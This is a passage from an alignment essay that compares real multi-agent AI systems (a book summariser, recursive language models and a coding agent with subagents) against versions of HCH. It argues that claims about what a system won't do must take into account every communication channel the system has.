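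Measuring every system against strong HCH has the opposite problem. Almost any program meets that standard, so we learn nothing about a system by finding that it does. Because strong HCH can carry out any computation, even a spelling checker "approximates" it if each node performs one step of the program.

The requirement that one call correspond to one node rules out the spelling checker, which makes no calls. But a system whose helpers answer only once would still meet the requirement, because nodes in strong HCH don't have to use follow-up messages. Saying that this system fits strong HCH would be true, but it would hide the fact that no helper can be kept working indefinitely, which matters to anyone assessing the system's safety.

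A well-matched version also helps to explain poor results. Suppose a system correctly answers 60% of questions about long reports. A team of careful people under the same rules, with one question and one answer each, gets 75%. A second team, whose members can also go back to earlier helpers, gets 90%. The 15-point gap between the system and the first team is due to the model, and better training could close it. The second team gains its further 15 points from the different rules, so training the model to work more like the first team would not recover them. Someone who compared the system only with the second team would see a 30-point gap and wouldn't know whether to retrain the model or redesign the system.

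These figures are invented. Nobody can run the full idealised structure to get real ones, but small teams of people could estimate them for short tasks.

### What a system can do and what it won't do

The choice of version also depends on what we want to show. We can show that a system can do something by describing one way of doing it, ignoring any channels that this way doesn't use. But to show that a system won't do something, we have to consider every channel, because it might do it through one we left out.

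Suppose a company says that its coding agent can check every file in a two-million-line program. Weak HCH with data pointers is enough to support this claim, since each helper can check a few files and answer once. The company also says that no helper works for more than an hour before another one reviews its work. This second claim should be measured against strong HCH with data pointers, because a parent could use follow-up messages to keep telling the same helper to continue, even if the agent rarely sends them.

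Capability claims are usually about what a system can do and safety claims about what it won't do, so they may call for different versions of HCH, even for the same system. A claim that a system is too limited to solve some problem is about capability, but it needs the full list of channels, as a safety claim does.

Developers can also close a channel to make a claim easier to support. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased analysis to ask for a subagent that hasn't seen the earlier discussion. Weak HCH gives every node this independence. In a coding agent, independence also requires that the subagent can't find notes from the discussion in a shared file.

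Some groups of agents don't fit any version. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In HCH, every node works for whoever created it, so even the strong version is a poor description of a group of equals.

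Sometimes the choice of version doesn't matter. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so our confidence in the theorem doesn't depend on how the agents communicated. But our confidence in the agents' behaviour does depend on this, including whether they could change one another's database entries or only add new ones.

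### Models that have already been trained

A model trained by amplification and distillation may answer in a single call, with no channels to list. In that case, the version to measure it against depends on what H could do during amplification.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a perfectly trained model satisfies the same fixed-point equation, M(q) = H(q, M), for weak and strong HCH. The format of the messages differs, and Hubinger wrote that this "matters quite a lot". He was comparing plain text with text that contains pointers, but the same reasoning applies to follow-up messages.

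Suppose two laboratories each train a model that answers "What is 351 × 5019?" in one step. During training, H could ask each copy of the model only one question in the first laboratory, but in the second H could continue the conversation and pass on pointers to agents. With perfect training, the first model would approach weak HCH and the second strong HCH. Both would answer 1,761,669, so someone would have to look at the training records to tell which was which.

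The second laboratory also has to train its model on the later messages in a conversation. If distillation covers only first replies, H's follow-up messages in the next round will go to a model that has never learned to answer them. H could use the strong version's main feature, but the model would learn it badly or not at all.

Only a finite version of either ideal is achievable, and a commenter on Christiano's original post pointed out that this applies even to HCHᴾ. A model trained for four rounds should therefore be compared with a tree four levels deep.

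A developer might later put the first laboratory's model into software that lets calls send each other follow-up messages. Weak HCH is then the standard for a single call's answer, because training aimed at it, while strong HCH is the standard for how the calls work together.

Training a model on recursive runs doesn't necessarily make HCH the target. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs, it learned to manage a team by imitating individual turns in which the larger Qwen3-Coder did so. It still needs a team when it runs, whereas a distilled model would answer without one. Repeating this training would make it manage more like Qwen3-Coder, but wouldn't add levels to an HCH tree. The choice of version should therefore depend on the channels in the running system.

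### When meta-execution is the right comparison

Meta-execution is the right comparison only if calls receive the task through pointers and choose the steps for doing it. A model that reads a whole request and writes a plan for other models doesn't qualify, because it reads the task directly. A call that receives a pointer to a list and returns the largest number doesn't qualify either, because it does the task itself instead of choosing the steps.

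Recursive language models come close to meta-execution, since the root decides what code to run on a prompt it hasn't read. But the root chooses its own steps and answers the user's question. Suppose instead that a browsing agent keeps the current web page in one variable and its history in another. The agent's software passes both variables to a recursive language model with the question "What should the agent do next?" The reply might be "Choose the 10:40 train, and remember that the 9:15 is full." The software carries out the action, saves the new history and repeats the question. The model's calls now choose every step for an agent whose situation they access through pointers, as in meta-execution.

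Strictly speaking, this system is weak HCH with data pointers and indirection, because the calls can't send follow-up messages. Meta-execution is the nearest named version. But calling the system meta-execution doesn't show that it has the security benefit Christiano wanted, because the root could print the whole page and read it. Anyone claiming that benefit would need records of how much each call read.

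### Three systems

The table applies the procedure to two of the systems described earlier and to a coding agent like Claude Code, whose subagents share a folder of files and can be resumed. The recursive language model is the standard version, with a recursion depth of 1.

| Channel | Book summariser | Recursive language model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request in text and an answer in text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
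| Earlier answers copied into a later request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data passed on unread | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another message to a call that has answered | No | No | Yes |
| Telling one call how to reach another | No | No | Yes |
| Changing data that another call is using | No | No | Yes |
| **Weakest version that fits** | Weak HCH | Weak HCH with data pointers | Strong HCH with data pointers, apart from the last channel |

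Weak HCH could still be the standard for the book summariser described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), even though each call sees earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as fit in its context of 2,048 tokens. Nodes in weak HCH can't communicate sideways like this, but the same text could travel through the nodes above them. A node could return its own summary together with the latest summaries from the levels below, and its parent could copy them into the next request. The messages would be longer, but the tree would have the same number of nodes.

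Weak HCH fits the system less well at the top of the tree. In weak HCH, the top node would have to receive the whole book before dividing it, whereas here a fixed program divides the book and gives each passage to a call. It seems better to keep weak HCH as the ideal and list the program as a deviation than to add data pointers so that the top node could do this job. With pointers, the ideal would let a node choose which passage another node reads, and no call in the real system makes that choice.

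The tree is also finite, with a recursion depth of 3 for the longest books, and GPT-3 replaces H. The training procedure fits weak HCH too, because people judged each summary using the same material the model had. But reinforcement learning pushed the model towards summaries that people would prefer, so the target is closer to max-HCH.

Another deviation is in what counts as a good answer. A node in HCH should return whatever is most helpful to its parent. Wu and colleagues instead treated each summary as a separate training task and passed no reward from one part of the tree to another. They therefore rewarded a call that summarised chapter 3 for a summary that people liked, whether or not it helped the call above.

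The calls in a training run also differed from each other more than nodes in HCH do. A model learned to combine summaries that an earlier model had written, so when it later ran the whole tree by itself, its own summaries differed slightly from those it had trained on. Wu and colleagues didn't measure this effect systematically, but they found that further training on the lowest level generally improved the ratings of summaries one level up.

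If a call that combines summaries could open the passages behind them, the right comparison would become weak HCH with data pointers. People checking the system can already trace an isolated fact in a summary back through the tree to the original text. If the model could do this too, it could recover a clue left out of the first summary, but training might cost more because people judging the summary might have to read the same passages. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting training examples from people who read whole books would cost over 50 times as much per example.

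The **recursive language model** needs data pointers because its root can cut out part of a prompt and send it to a subcall without reading it. Its answer can also be longer than any model's context, because the root's code can join the subcalls' answers in a variable and return the variable. This resembles the sorting example, where nodes return pointers to lists they have never seen in full.

The Python session is a computational notebook, which is one of the workspaces on Ought's list. Ought added the condition that H should see only a limited part of the workspace at a time. Recursive language models meet this condition because the root sees only the beginning of what its code prints.

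The root can overwrite its own variables, but this affects only its later work, because each subcall has its own copy of the text it received. Although overwriting them looks like a breach of immutability, it is closer to a person crossing out their own notes than to the node rearranging the hospital's waiting list.

Other deviations matter more. In the tests with GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subcalls, whereas HCH has the same H at every node. The root also writes loops, so a single decision can start thousands of calls. In HCH, H would have to send each question individually or delegate the sending to other nodes. The root's own work is also limited by its context. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a context of 272,000 tokens fills up after 136 turns, although each turn can start any number of subcalls.

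If the software were changed slightly so that each subcall also returned an identifier the root could use to continue the conversation, strong HCH with data pointers would become the right comparison.

In the coding agent, file paths serve as data pointers, since a subagent can open a file or pass its path to another agent without opening it. The identifiers of finished subagents serve as agent pointers.

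A channel like this is easy to leave off the list. claudefa.st, a guide for Claude Code users, first said that resuming a finished subagent required an experimental setting, then corrected this because the feature works by default. Anyone who relied on the earlier advice would have chosen weak HCH with data pointers and missed the possibility that one subagent might keep working through many rounds. The guide also describes a session in which a subagent used its own earlier decisions in eight separate rounds without a reminder.

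Like the other two systems, the agent has a finite depth and a model in place of H. Its most serious deviation is that the contents behind both kinds of pointer can change, so one subagent's edit can make another's report wrong. A log of what each agent read and wrote would show whether this happened in a particular run.

Developers can reduce this deviation without changing the verdict. Version-control software gives every saved state of a project a permanent identifier. If requests include this identifier as well as the path, every agent that follows the reference will find the same contents. Forks can protect an agent's state in a similar way.

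Removing the ability to message subagents would change the verdict. Each subagent would then answer once, and weak HCH with data pointers would fit, although agents could still leave messages for each other in the shared files. In many runs, each subagent probably answers only once already, since Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks that end in a summary. Weak HCH with data pointers is enough to explain how such a run reached a good answer, but a promise about what the agent will never do must also account for the channels that the run didn't use.
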